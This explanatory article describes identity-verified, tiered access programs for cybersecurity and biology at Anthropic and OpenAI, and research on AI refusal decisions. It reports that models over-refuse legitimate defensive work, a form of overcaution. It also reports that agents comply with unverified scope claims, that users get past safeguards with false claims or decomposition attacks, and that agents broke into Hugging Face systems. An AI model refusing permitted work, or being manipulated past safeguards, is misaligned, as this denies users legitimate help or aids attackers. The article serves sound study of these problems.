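# Identity verification and tiered access as evidence of intent in AI refusal decisions

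## Why a prompt cannot show who is asking

AI companies build their language models to refuse certain requests, mainly those whose answers could help someone do serious harm. This is hard to do well in cybersecurity and biology, because the same answer often helps people doing lawful, useful work. Some companies have therefore begun to vet people and organizations and relax some safeguards for those they approve. Such a scheme is called a trusted access program. A credential is any fact that the company has checked and attached to an account, such as an employer or a certification.

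The owner of a computer system pays a penetration tester to break into it and report the weak points. The tester learns that the owner's server runs software with a known flaw and asks a model for an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. A criminal who has found the same software on a hospital's server can type the same request, word for word, and use the same answer. The request is dual-use, meaning that its answer helps both legitimate work and serious harm. Declining it is an over-refusal when the tester asks, because the model refuses a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose, and answering it is an under-refusal when the criminal asks, because the model helps someone who means harm. A system that sees only the text has to treat the two users alike, so it will get one of them wrong.

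Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gave the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Whether this question is harmless depends on who asks it and why. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models refuse biological requests, starts from the same problem. Some developers refuse broad categories of biology requests and block useful science, while others are permissive and risk misuse.

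Many security requests can be judged without knowing who is asking. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts security requests into four groups in its July 2026 notes on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Writing ransomware is prohibited for everyone, while debugging and installing patches are benign. The two groups in between are low-risk and high-risk dual use, and the high-risk group includes penetration testing and exploit development. According to Anthropic, the question that separates legitimate from harmful cases there is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The text of a request cannot establish either fact.

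Both errors are common in current models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to analyze the flaw in each of 430 vulnerable programs, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and write an exploit. Three security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a working attack. The researchers counted the analyses and the low-rated proofs of concept as safe requests and everything else as risky. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused almost nothing and succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check.

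These labels describe only the request, not who made it. A tester with a signed contract also has a legitimate use for the "risky" exploit, so the figures understate the true rate of over-refusal for that user. Even when judging content alone, two experts rating the same proof of concept put it on the same side of the safe/risky threshold only 82% of the time.

Over-refusal can also hamper a defender during an emergency. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Saebo and colleagues recount that frontier models refused to help with critical parts of the defense, and that Hugging Face switched to open-weight models.

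### Classifier blocks and model refusals

A request can fail at two points, which users often cannot tell apart. In a model refusal, the model itself declines because of its training. OpenAI described such training in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its coding agent Codex. The company wrote a policy and generated training examples to make the model refuse to develop malware, but noted that legitimate work, such as programming the core of an operating system, may involve similar techniques.

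A classifier block comes from a separate system that scans requests or answers and stops some of them. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) record blocks separately from the model's own refusals because a blocked user receives nothing that the model wrote. According to OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an automated check may delay or withhold an answer, and rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to stop many benign requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

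Provider blocks now far outnumber refusals by the models themselves, at least on security tasks. Of the 5,614 refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded from closed models, 5,586 (99.5%) came from the provider's filters or from a fallback, in which the provider hands the request to another model. The models might still have refused without the filters. With GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals came at once, before the model had done any work that could show whether it would have helped. The filter stopped some older models much later. Claude Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens (word fragments) on average before a refusal, and in 12 cases Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in the workspace.

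A trusted access program may relax either the blocking classifiers or the model's own refusals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers approved security professionals "reduced blocking classifiers". A company can also give approved users a permissive model, one trained to refuse less in one field. Loosening the classifiers doesn't change the model's training, so the model may still refuse an approved user's request after it passes them.

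### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

A user's explanation in the prompt cannot show who is asking, because a criminal can claim as easily as a security tester that the client has approved the work in writing.

A statement helps distinguish two groups only to the extent that one group makes it more often than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for an exploit, 950 of them testers and 50 criminals. If nine in ten members of each group claim to have permission, the claim comes from 855 testers and 45 criminals. Criminals make up 5% of those who claim permission, the same as their share of everyone who asked, so the claim gives the model no evidence of who is asking. Now suppose that only half of the testers mention permission, since honest people do not always expect to justify routine work. The claim then comes from 475 testers and 45 criminals, which raises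 the criminals' share to almost 9% and makes a claim of permission count slightly against the person who makes it.

A claim that did work would not keep working for long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Open problems with Claude's constitution*, discusses a user who says they are a nurse in order to get an answer. People learn which claims succeed and tell others, so he thinks a model needs a decision rule that holds up even when users largely know what it is. He would accept a long chat history in which the user credibly comes across as a nurse, but not a bare claim in the first message. Faking a long history takes more effort, though probably not much more for someone who can have another model write it.

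Attackers can also avoid making any claim about themselves. Wybitul describes decomposition attacks, in which the attacker splits a clearly harmful question into ordinary ones that a model will answer. Wybitul also points out that safety training and most filters infer the user's situation from the chat, where the user can easily fabricate it, and proposes making access to sensitive content depend on verified credentials.

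The security company Irregular argues in *Same Request, Different Outcome* that refusal policies that rely on stated intent, topic bans or lists of offensive techniques give inconsistent decisions and restrict defenders too much. Fichman, Bodenheimer and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose weighing the offensive risk of the requested content against its defensive benefit. This makes better use of the prompt and may well settle many cases where one clearly outweighs the other, but it cannot distinguish a security tester from a criminal, because both want the same content.

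### What claims of authorization do to refusals

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse people whose purpose is known to be legitimate. Its 2,390 prompts came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for the rest. They refused most often on system hardening (43.8%) and malware analysis (34.3%), and never on log analysis.

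The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that claimed authorization, for instance by mentioning the blue team (the defending side) or the competition, and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers had a model rewrite the prompts to remove the claims and keep the technical content, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that people who try to trick them often pose as authorized researchers. The second explanation fits the arithmetic above.

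The finding is suggestive, but it rests on few prompts. The published rates imply that only some 100 to 150 of the 2,390 contained a claim of authorization, so the drop after rewriting amounts to about ten refusals. The most striking figure in the paper, a refusal rate of 50% where a prompt combined a claim with an offensive keyword, appears to come from about ten prompts in all. There are other weaknesses:

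- Campbell and colleagues sorted the prompts by keyword and did not match them by task, so the prompts with claims may simply have asked for more sensitive things.
- They describe no second run of the unchanged prompts, which would have shown how much the answers vary by chance.
- Their automatic count overstates refusals. In a sample of 200 answers it found 50%, where human readers found 35%.

Newer models have also erred by complying too readily. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, on web security tasks in government, healthcare, power and transportation. The researchers think an agent should always refuse in these four areas. In realistic settings, six of the eight models refused 5% of the time or less. When the researchers asked the models afterwards why they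 had complied, a common reason was that the prompt set out a scope and rules of engagement. A real contract for a penetration test would contain these terms, but nobody had to prove that a contract existed. The models' after-the-fact explanations may not show what drove their decisions.

In a contrasting example from the same paper, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code refused to help a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer, because it could not verify the claim. Jones and colleagues consider that refusal appropriate, but they note that an agent that always behaved this way would be useless to real security staff. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed tasks it had already helped with, it asked for documents proving authorization, which anyone can easily forge.

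The most recent measurements are from November 2026. Saebo and colleagues took 50 of their tasks and put a short personal context in front of each prompt. The user was a student with a lab assignment, a member of the software's security team, a penetration tester with written authorization, or a researcher running a benchmark. Three of the five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, hardly reacted. The other two reacted in opposite ways:

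| Model | What the researchers measured | No context | With a context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Safe requests it answered | 53.4% | 37.0% to 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Risky requests it refused | 54.5% | 20.8% to 50.6% |

Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, so the explanation only reduced the help its users got with safe ones. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the explanation mainly got risky requests through. In both models, the student's story had the largest effect, although it mentions no client or written permission. Each model ran only once, and the smallest shifts in the table amount to two or three requests, but the largest are too big to dismiss. Filters made nearly all the refusals in this benchmark, so the results probably show how classifiers respond to such claims more than how the models do.

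Together, these studies suggest that the effect of a claim depends on which system receives it and hardly at all on whether it is true. The students in the competition told the truth and got more refusals, while the agents that Jones and colleagues tested mostly complied when they should have refused.

### Identity, login and permission

A company that wants better evidence than the prompt has to get it from outside the conversation. This involves three separate steps, which people often treat as one and call "verification".

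Identity verification establishes that a person or organization is who they say they are, usually using documents, a selfie or a business registry. It normally happens once, when the user applies. Authentication happens at every login and establishes that whoever is signing in controls the account, for example with a password or a hardware key. Authorization determines what that account may do.

Applicants to Anthropic's program supply details about themselves and their organization, approved accounts must meet sign-in rules, and an access tier determines which kinds of work the company unlocks. Each of these steps can succeed while another fails. A thief with a stolen password may log in to an account whose owner Anthropic checked carefully, and a correctly identified user may ask for something outside their tier.

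The word "authorization" also has two meanings here. An AI company can authorize an account to request exploits, and the owner of a server can authorize a tester to attack it. A trusted access program grants only the first kind of authorization, and the tester must get the second from the client. A tester approved by the AI company still commits a crime by using the exploit on a system whose owner never agreed.

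### Origins in banking

These programs are modeled on banks' know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to verify who its clients are before it provides certain services. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government extend these rules to companies that rent out computing power for AI. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI computing. Under the proposal, they would keep records on customers above a certain threshold of computing power, report those that matched a high-risk profile, and refuse service where the government required it. The scheme was meant to oversee who trains powerful models, so it did not cover what an ordinary user may ask a finished one. Wybitul's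 2025 proposal applied customer verification to individual answers.

Programs for users of finished models grew out of complaints about blocked work. Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, according to Helton (2026), *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a first-hand account by a security practitioner. Helton was blocked in April 2026 after asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings of Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, let users apply to have the safeguards adjusted if they had been blocked from doing work they believed was legitimate. The form excluded organizations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store a customer's requests and answers. According to an older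 Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, users could not unlock uses with little or no defensive value, such as writing ransomware, through a self-service application. The program began with a single level of access, which Anthropic replaced with three tiers in October 2026.

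## How cybersecurity access programs change what a model will do

Anthropic and OpenAI run the two main access programs for cybersecurity. Both companies start from a strict default and loosen it in steps, with more vetting at each step. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work". Approval can loosen the classifiers or give the user a permissive model. OpenAI's figures suggest that changing the model matters far more for offensive work than loosening the classifiers.

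### The programs since February 2026

OpenAI launched its access program first. Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026, at the same time as the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer safeguards on security tasks, while a limited set of organizations used more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company also added more tiers and offered users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can analyze compiled software without its source code.

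In the same post, OpenAI argued that the risk of a security capability depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model. It did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", so it wanted to base access on objective criteria such as identity verification, and to automate the process over time.

Anthropic began with two separate access routes. In April it gave a group of organizations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced this arrangement and, in a footnote, an "upcoming Cyber Verification Program" for other security professionals. In its first months, the program relaxed safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. By June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic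 was planning to extend it to Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks.

Before it did so, Anthropic tried a way of sharing Mythos that depends less on who the user is. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) explains that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it. Anthropic therefore let customers on Claude's Enterprise plan have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. They had no way to ask Mythos for an exploit. This suits a team that wants to fix its own code, but not a penetration tester, who needs to direct the model.

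On October 6, Anthropic merged its two access routes into the current three-tier program, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

OpenAI reorganized its own program over the same months. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* presented Trusted Access for Cyber as one part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported the same month that approved security vendors could now build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products. On August 10, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the two current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, along with a new permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The latest addition, on November 5, was a model that OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find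 and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope the researcher sets.

Google and Microsoft were launch partners of Project Glasswing, and customers who use Claude through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can apply for any of the three tiers of Anthropic's program. Anthropic vets these customers itself, and they apply by linking their cloud account to its verification portal. Similarly, customers who use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval.

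### Anthropic's three tiers

Nobody needs approval for everyday secure programming. Anthropic lets any user review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts with its public models. The Cyber Verification Program is for people whose work goes further and gets blocked, and it divides that work as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, imitating real attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure to test it, and research into the most severe techniques |
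| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer because of demand | None |

Every tier includes Mythos from version 5.1 onward, and Opus and Sonnet from version 5.5 onward. The public can use Mythos 5 only as Claude Fable 5, which blocks dual-use security work. Approved users therefore get both a stronger model and looser safeguards, even in the lowest tier.

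Application requirements increase steeply between the tiers. For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work in their own words and accept the terms, and organizations also confirm that they follow certain sign-in and key-handling rules. These requirements fit a target of two days.

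For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence that the applicant really does offensive security work, and the evidence depends on the kind of applicant:

- An in-house team shows that its employer has a serious security program, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international standard for managing information security) or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It names the team and its lead and gives its approximate size. It also supplies testers' certifications, public research or a redacted test report.
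- A testing firm needs one strong proof in its own name. This can be a testing accreditation, full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the right to assign catalog numbers to new vulnerabilities, or recent credit for finding one.
- A smaller firm that has none of these must be at least a year old, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and hand over a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
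- A government team supplies the same details as an in-house team, without the proof of a wider security program.

Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval. Anthropic prefers evidence that its reviewers can check independently, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's website. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence has to match the applicant's. These rules make the credential far harder to fake than a claim in a prompt.

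The evidence still concerns the applicant's general work much more than the job at hand. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This gives Anthropic a general promise about the owner's permission, but testers aren't asked to upload that permission each time they want an exploit.

Specialized Access is for organizations that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks banks use to pay each other. Applicants must show that they have authority to test these systems and list the activities that Red Team Access does not let them carry out. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic directs most operators to Defense Access.

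An applicant who asks for a high tier and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

No tier removes every restriction. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference for all approved users, including the organizations that test power grids. It also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious intent. Such a statement is easier to believe than a claim of good intent, because almost nobody gains anything by announcing a bad purpose. Approval applies only to cybersecurity, so safeguards in other fields, such as biology, do not change.

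### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

Daybreak Blue covers roughly the same work as Anthropic's Defense Access: sorting vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analyzing malware, writing detection rules, responding to incidents and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Companies, governments and individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. Red is open only to businesses, though OpenAI notes that a few individuals may have access as an exception.

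OpenAI describes its entry conditions more generally than Anthropic does. It may ask about the applicant's organization, security capabilities and intended work. It then weighs identity and trust checks, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval.

What a tier changes depends on the model, and the differences are large:

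| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Refuses less | Refuses less |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Refuses less |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Refuses less |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Refuses less |
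| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Refuses less, after a separate approval |

The exception is people who have only Blue switched on but belong to an organization with Red approval. The three models in that row also refuse less for them. A sixth permissive or older option, GPT-5.5-Cyber, remains available only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will remove it from its API in February 2027.

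Individual researchers can normally get only Blue, and that approval makes no difference on OpenAI's newest general models. On GPT-6.2 Astra, they face the same safeguards as someone who never applied. They benefit only if they use an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users. By contrast, Anthropic's Defense Access includes the company's strongest models but limits the kinds of work they will do.

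### The path from application to answer

Suppose a penetration testing firm wants one of its testers to use GPT-5.6-Cyber. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. If OpenAI approves the firm for Daybreak Red, the firm becomes eligible but sees no change at first, because every control starts switched off.

The firm must then decide who may use the access. If the tester works through OpenAI's programming interface (API), an owner of the firm's account enables Red in the settings of one project, which is a compartment of the account with its own keys. The default project doesn't qualify. If the tester works in Codex with a ChatGPT login, an administrator enables Red for the tester's role. OpenAI says the change takes effect in about 15 minutes for a project and about 10 for a role.

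Even after approval, the tester has to opt in before requests are treated differently. In the Codex app, a switch next to the choice of model is off by default, and the tester must turn it on before sending the request. Through the API, the request must include a setting that names the tier and must also name the model. Choosing Red in that setting does not switch the tester to GPT-5.6-Cyber, and choosing a model does not grant access to it. The permissive model receives the request only when approval, project or role, setting and model all match.

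A tester who selects the general model GPT-6.1 Terra and the Red setting gets the same model as everyone else, but with fewer refusals. If the setting is missing, OpenAI applies standard safeguards and the model answers as usual. The tester therefore can't tell from an ordinary answer whether the access is on, and may not notice the mistake until a request fails.

On Anthropic's developer platform, an administrator assigns the tier to a workspace, which separates one group's users and keys from the rest. Again, the default workspace doesn't qualify. In Claude Enterprise, the administrator assigns the tier to a custom role. On the individual and Team plans, access turns on automatically after approval, and on a Team plan it applies to every user. Customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud have to turn the tier on for each linked account, and they wait about five more business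 days for Mythos.

Exceeding a seat limit can also cut off existing access. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic counts every administrator of the organization as a user, even those who do no testing. A hypothetical firm with 70 testers in its approved workspaces and eight administrators who do other work would have 78 users against a limit of 75. On the developer platform, all its workspaces would lose access until it removed three users. New members must belong to the team that the firm named in its application.

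An approved organization can have thousands of employees and may also run products for customers through the same account. If approval loosened the safeguards everywhere, the company's accountants and its customers' users would get exploit-writing models along with the security team. Anthropic advises customers to treat each tier like any other privileged access and give it only to people who need it. OpenAI gives similar advice and forbids customers to turn on Daybreak for traffic from their own customers. The separate setting for each request also lets an approved tester do ordinary programming under standard safeguards.

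Approval belongs to the account, not to the person who passed the check. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) described applying from a private account in September, shortly before the three tiers arrived. He showed his ID, filled in a form about his work and pointed to his blog and public profiles as evidence. Anthropic treats even a private account as an organization, so he learned that approval there would not carry over to his employer's account. Someone approved on a private account can therefore make the same request at work and be refused.

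### One flaw at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) compares what different users get. It uses the example of a critical flaw in React Server Components, cataloged as CVE-2025-55182, which React's developers had disclosed in December 2025. Many websites use React Server Components to build their pages, and an attacker who exploits the flaw can run commands on the website's server.

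The first request was for a proof of concept with a working exploit, plus a file to document it. It linked to two public pages about the flaw and did not mention a purpose, an employer or any permission.

With the default GPT-5.5, either a classifier stopped the chat and the user saw a notice that it had been flagged, with a link to the access program, or the model itself declined and offered safer help. That help included a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version, rules for detecting attacks, and documentation without exploit details. A defender could use all of these, but none would show whether a patch had fixed the vulnerability.

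As requested, GPT-5.5 with trusted access built a small vulnerable server to practice on, wrote an exploit for it, ran both and documented the steps. OpenAI presents this as a defensive task, because a team can attack its own copy before and after patching and see whether the attack still works.

Looser classifiers explain why the flag disappeared but don't fully explain why the model itself stopped declining. The model's answers may vary from one run to the next, or OpenAI may somehow tell the model that the user has been approved.

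The second request was to test the exploit on a live target, identified only by a placeholder web address, by running a harmless command that reports the machine's operating system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but offered to help identify which of the user's own systems might be exposed and to plan checks that don't involve exploiting anything.

GPT-5.5-Cyber, then available only to a small group of defenders of critical infrastructure, complied. It wrote a program to look for signs of the vulnerable software at the given address, attempt the exploit and record the results. It then ran the program against the local practice server, broke in and retrieved the system information. Because the published result comes from that practice server, the example shows the model preparing an attack on a live system but not carrying it out.

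In this example, the lower level of access allows attacks on a copy on the user's own machine, and the higher level also allows attacks on a system in use. This is a sensible distinction, since running an exploit against a practice server harms nobody, while running it against a live address may be a crime. But the second request did not include the target's owner, so GPT-5.5 had no information with which to rule out exploitation of a third-party system, which OpenAI says its safeguards still block under trusted access. For the user of GPT-5.5-Cyber, approval for access took the place of that information.

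OpenAI chose the example itself and shows one answer per request, so the example is weak evidence of how often each model would respond this way. It does separate the effect of permission from the effect of skill fairly well, because OpenAI says it trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not expect the Cyber model to score higher on every security test. Later permissive models don't allow such a clean comparison, because OpenAI describes GPT-6 Cyber as a major advance in finding and fixing vulnerabilities as well.

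OpenAI's Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate measures the share of advanced security requests that a model answers. According to August figures in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% by default and 2% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026) gives a rate of 57.3% for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber.

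Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, according to Axios. Removing them raised the share of answered requests by only half a percentage point, so the model's own training must have caused nearly all the remaining refusals. In the benchmark by Saebo and colleagues, nearly all refusals came from the providers' filters, but their count shows only what stopped each request first. For GPT-5.6 Sol and requests of this kind, the model's training would still lead to refusals if the filters were removed.

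A score of 2% means that a penetration tester with Blue approval would notice almost no difference when asking for what testers are most likely to need. Blue could still be useful for analyzing malware or checking patches, because the test covers the kind of work for which OpenAI created Red.

### Why approved users still meet blocks

The most common causes are probably mundane. The user may be signed in to the wrong organization, working in a project that lacks the permission, or using a model that the tier does not affect, or may have the switch turned off. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell approved users to check such things first.

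A request can also be blocked because it falls outside the user's tier. A company's security team with Defense Access can analyze malware but may be blocked when it asks for an exploit tool, because that requires Red Team Access. The team can't fix this by changing its settings and has to apply for the higher tier. Applying won't help if Anthropic prohibits the requested activity in every tier.

Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still encounter both model refusals and classifier blocks during work their tier allows, and says it is refining its safeguards to reduce these false positives. Even the reduced classifiers have to distinguish permitted exploit development from forbidden extortion tools, although the code for both is much the same.

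The classifiers can also react to text the user did not write. When one interrupted van de Meer in Claude Code, an older model, Opus 4.8, took over the conversation, although he had not planned any offensive security work. He had seen similar interruptions while tracking down a crash in the FreeBSD operating system. Citing Anthropic's help pages, he explains that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. He had no approval at that point, but an approved user's session contains the same kinds of material, and a malware analyst's files are full of hostile code.

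OpenAI tells approved users that they may still encounter system-level blocks, which can appear as an error code through the API, and written refusals from the model. Daybreak Blue mainly loosens the system-level measures, so someone who gets a written refusal from GPT-5.6 Sol may have a correctly configured account and still need a different model.

The wording of a request also still matters after a user is approved. OpenAI says that safeguards may still stop an approved user when a request looks offensive or abusive, or is too ambiguous to complete safely. They may therefore be more likely to block a tester who asks for an attack on an unexplained address than one who describes the system and the scope of the test, even though nobody verifies that description. When a clearly defensive request fails despite a correct setup, OpenAI asks the user to send its support staff the exact error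 and a short, redacted description of the task. It warns users not to include secrets, exploit targets or a client's confidential data, so the staff must judge the complaint without some of the facts that would settle it.

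## How biology programs and enterprise agreements vet institutions

Individuals can join the lowest tier of either cybersecurity program, but OpenAI's biology programs are for organizations. A researcher without an eligible institution therefore has no comparable way to get access. OpenAI vets the organization, which then chooses which staff get access and is responsible for how they use it.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes applying banks' customer checks to biosecurity. Research institutions already vet scientists when they hire and train them, and they review research for biosafety and ethics. An AI company can build on that work instead of repeating it. The proposal combines verified identity and institutional accountability with monitoring, which includes screening the model's answers and looking for suspicious patterns of use. A company that only checked identity would miss someone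 who slowly drifts into misuse, but it needs the identity check to know who was responsible for any misuse that monitoring finds.

### OpenAI's biology programs

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company first treated a model as highly capable in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent with stronger safeguards. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards hinder some researchers with beneficial aims. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a way around these safeguards if they already have a service agreement with the company. An institution requests an application from its account representative, and OpenAI then considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the models.

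Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization or other acute risks, applies its usage policies and monitors for abuse.

Organizations can also apply through a public form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. This tier covers OpenAI's mainline models. The applicant must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to the organization and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission. A vaccine maker seeking help with vaccines easily meets this condition, but an advertising agency would have to justify a request for help with virology.

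The permitted uses include developing drugs, vaccines and diagnostics, analyzing genomes, supervised teaching and regulatory work. Each customer may use the access only for the activities in its own approved application.

OpenAI reserves its strongest biology models for a separate program. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented the first of them on April 16. GPT-Rosalind did better than GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research work such as searching databases and designing laboratory protocols. In a test with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the model predicted how unpublished RNA sequences would function. The best of its ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores by human experts, though counting only the best attempt overstates the model's typical performance.

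An organization that wants GPT-Rosalind must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict access to approved users in a secure environment. At first, only Enterprise customers in the United States could qualify. In May, OpenAI began sponsoring access for developers of biodefense tools anywhere in the world and extended access to selected US government and allied partners. One of the first developers was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds systems that screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Since September 11, eligible organizations in all countries have been able to apply for ordinary access.

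OpenAI's announcement describes what GPT-Rosalind can do, but not which requests it answers that other models refuse. Readers therefore can't easily tell how much of the benefit comes from what the model is allowed to answer and how much from its greater skill. By contrast, OpenAI said the main change in the first GPT-5.5-Cyber was in what it was allowed to answer.

### Anthropic's program for biologists

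Anthropic is building an equivalent, but has published less about it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the number of biology blocks on the model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. Anthropic still barred general users from dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development, and that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use the Opus models for now. Anthropic was working with the US government on a program to give life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models. It had enrolled the first participants but did not state the entry conditions. Anthropic's page for its research app, *Claude Science (beta)*, also mentions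 expanded access for vetted research organizations.

The August announcement also included free and discounted subscriptions for scientists. The head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution qualifies by completing a verification form and can then add the laboratory's other researchers. This check affects only the price, so Fable will still block a user's professional questions even if Anthropic has confirmed that the user runs a university virology laboratory.

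### What an agreement adds to an identity check

An identity check normally happens once. An enterprise agreement, a contract between the AI company and an organization, adds duties that last as long as the access does. OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Biology Research include examples of such duties.

When a biotechnology company applies to OpenAI, the employee who submits the form declares that they have authority to sign and that the answers are accurate. If any answer stops being true, the company must tell OpenAI. A false answer or an unreported change counts as a material breach, a violation serious enough to put the whole contract at risk.

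The terms also cover how the company supervises its own staff:

- It has policies on misconduct and channels for reporting it, such as anonymous reports.
- It has basic controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate.
- It names one person who is responsible for insider threats and oversees use of the program.
- It tells OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorized access.

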